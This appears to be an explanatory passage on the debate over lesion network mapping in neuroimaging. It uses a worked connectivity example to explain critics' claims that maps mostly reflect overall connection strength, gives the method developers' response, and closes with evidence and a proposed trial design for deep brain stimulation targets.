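Suppose a brain has three regions with these connection strengths:

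| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

If a disease damages each region equally often, the map peaks at B because B has the strongest connections overall. Any other disease with evenly spread lesions would give the same peak.

The researchers found the same tendency in published maps, even though real lesions are not perfectly spread out. Of 102 maps, 78 resembled the sum of all connections more than chance would explain. One study had mapped lesions in patients who had lost the sense of controlling their own actions. When the researchers replaced those lesions with random ones, the new maps typically had a correlation of 0.84 with the original. They urge clinicians to reassess targets from these maps before using those targets in place of established ones.

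In *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, Voyles Askham (2026) reported the response from Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard, who both use the method, which Fox helped develop. They say careful studies also test for specificity by comparing lesions that cause a condition with lesions that don't. They reanalysed their data with statisticians and concluded that the maps do contain information about particular conditions. Fox acknowledged, however, that the group had never published a clear guide to these tests.

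Van den Heuvel doubts that more testing can fix a method that draws every map from the same connectivity data. He and his colleagues compared 78 maps with maps from random artificial lesions and found no significant difference for 70 of them. But neither a non-significant difference nor the formula proves that a map contains nothing specific. In the example, a disease that damages mostly A would produce a different map from one that damages mostly C. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London, told Voyles Askham that the truth is somewhere between the two sides.

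A target from a disputed map could still help patients. The conference abstract *Lesion-related epilepsy maps to a common brain network* compared lesions from 76 people who developed epilepsy after a stroke with 625 control lesions. In a separate group of 30 patients, deep brain stimulation tended to work better when the stimulation site was more strongly connected to the resulting network (r = 0.63). This is evidence that the network is a useful place to intervene, but stimulating any well-connected site might help. A trial could test this by randomly assigning patients to the map's target, an established target or an equally well-connected site chosen without using lesions.
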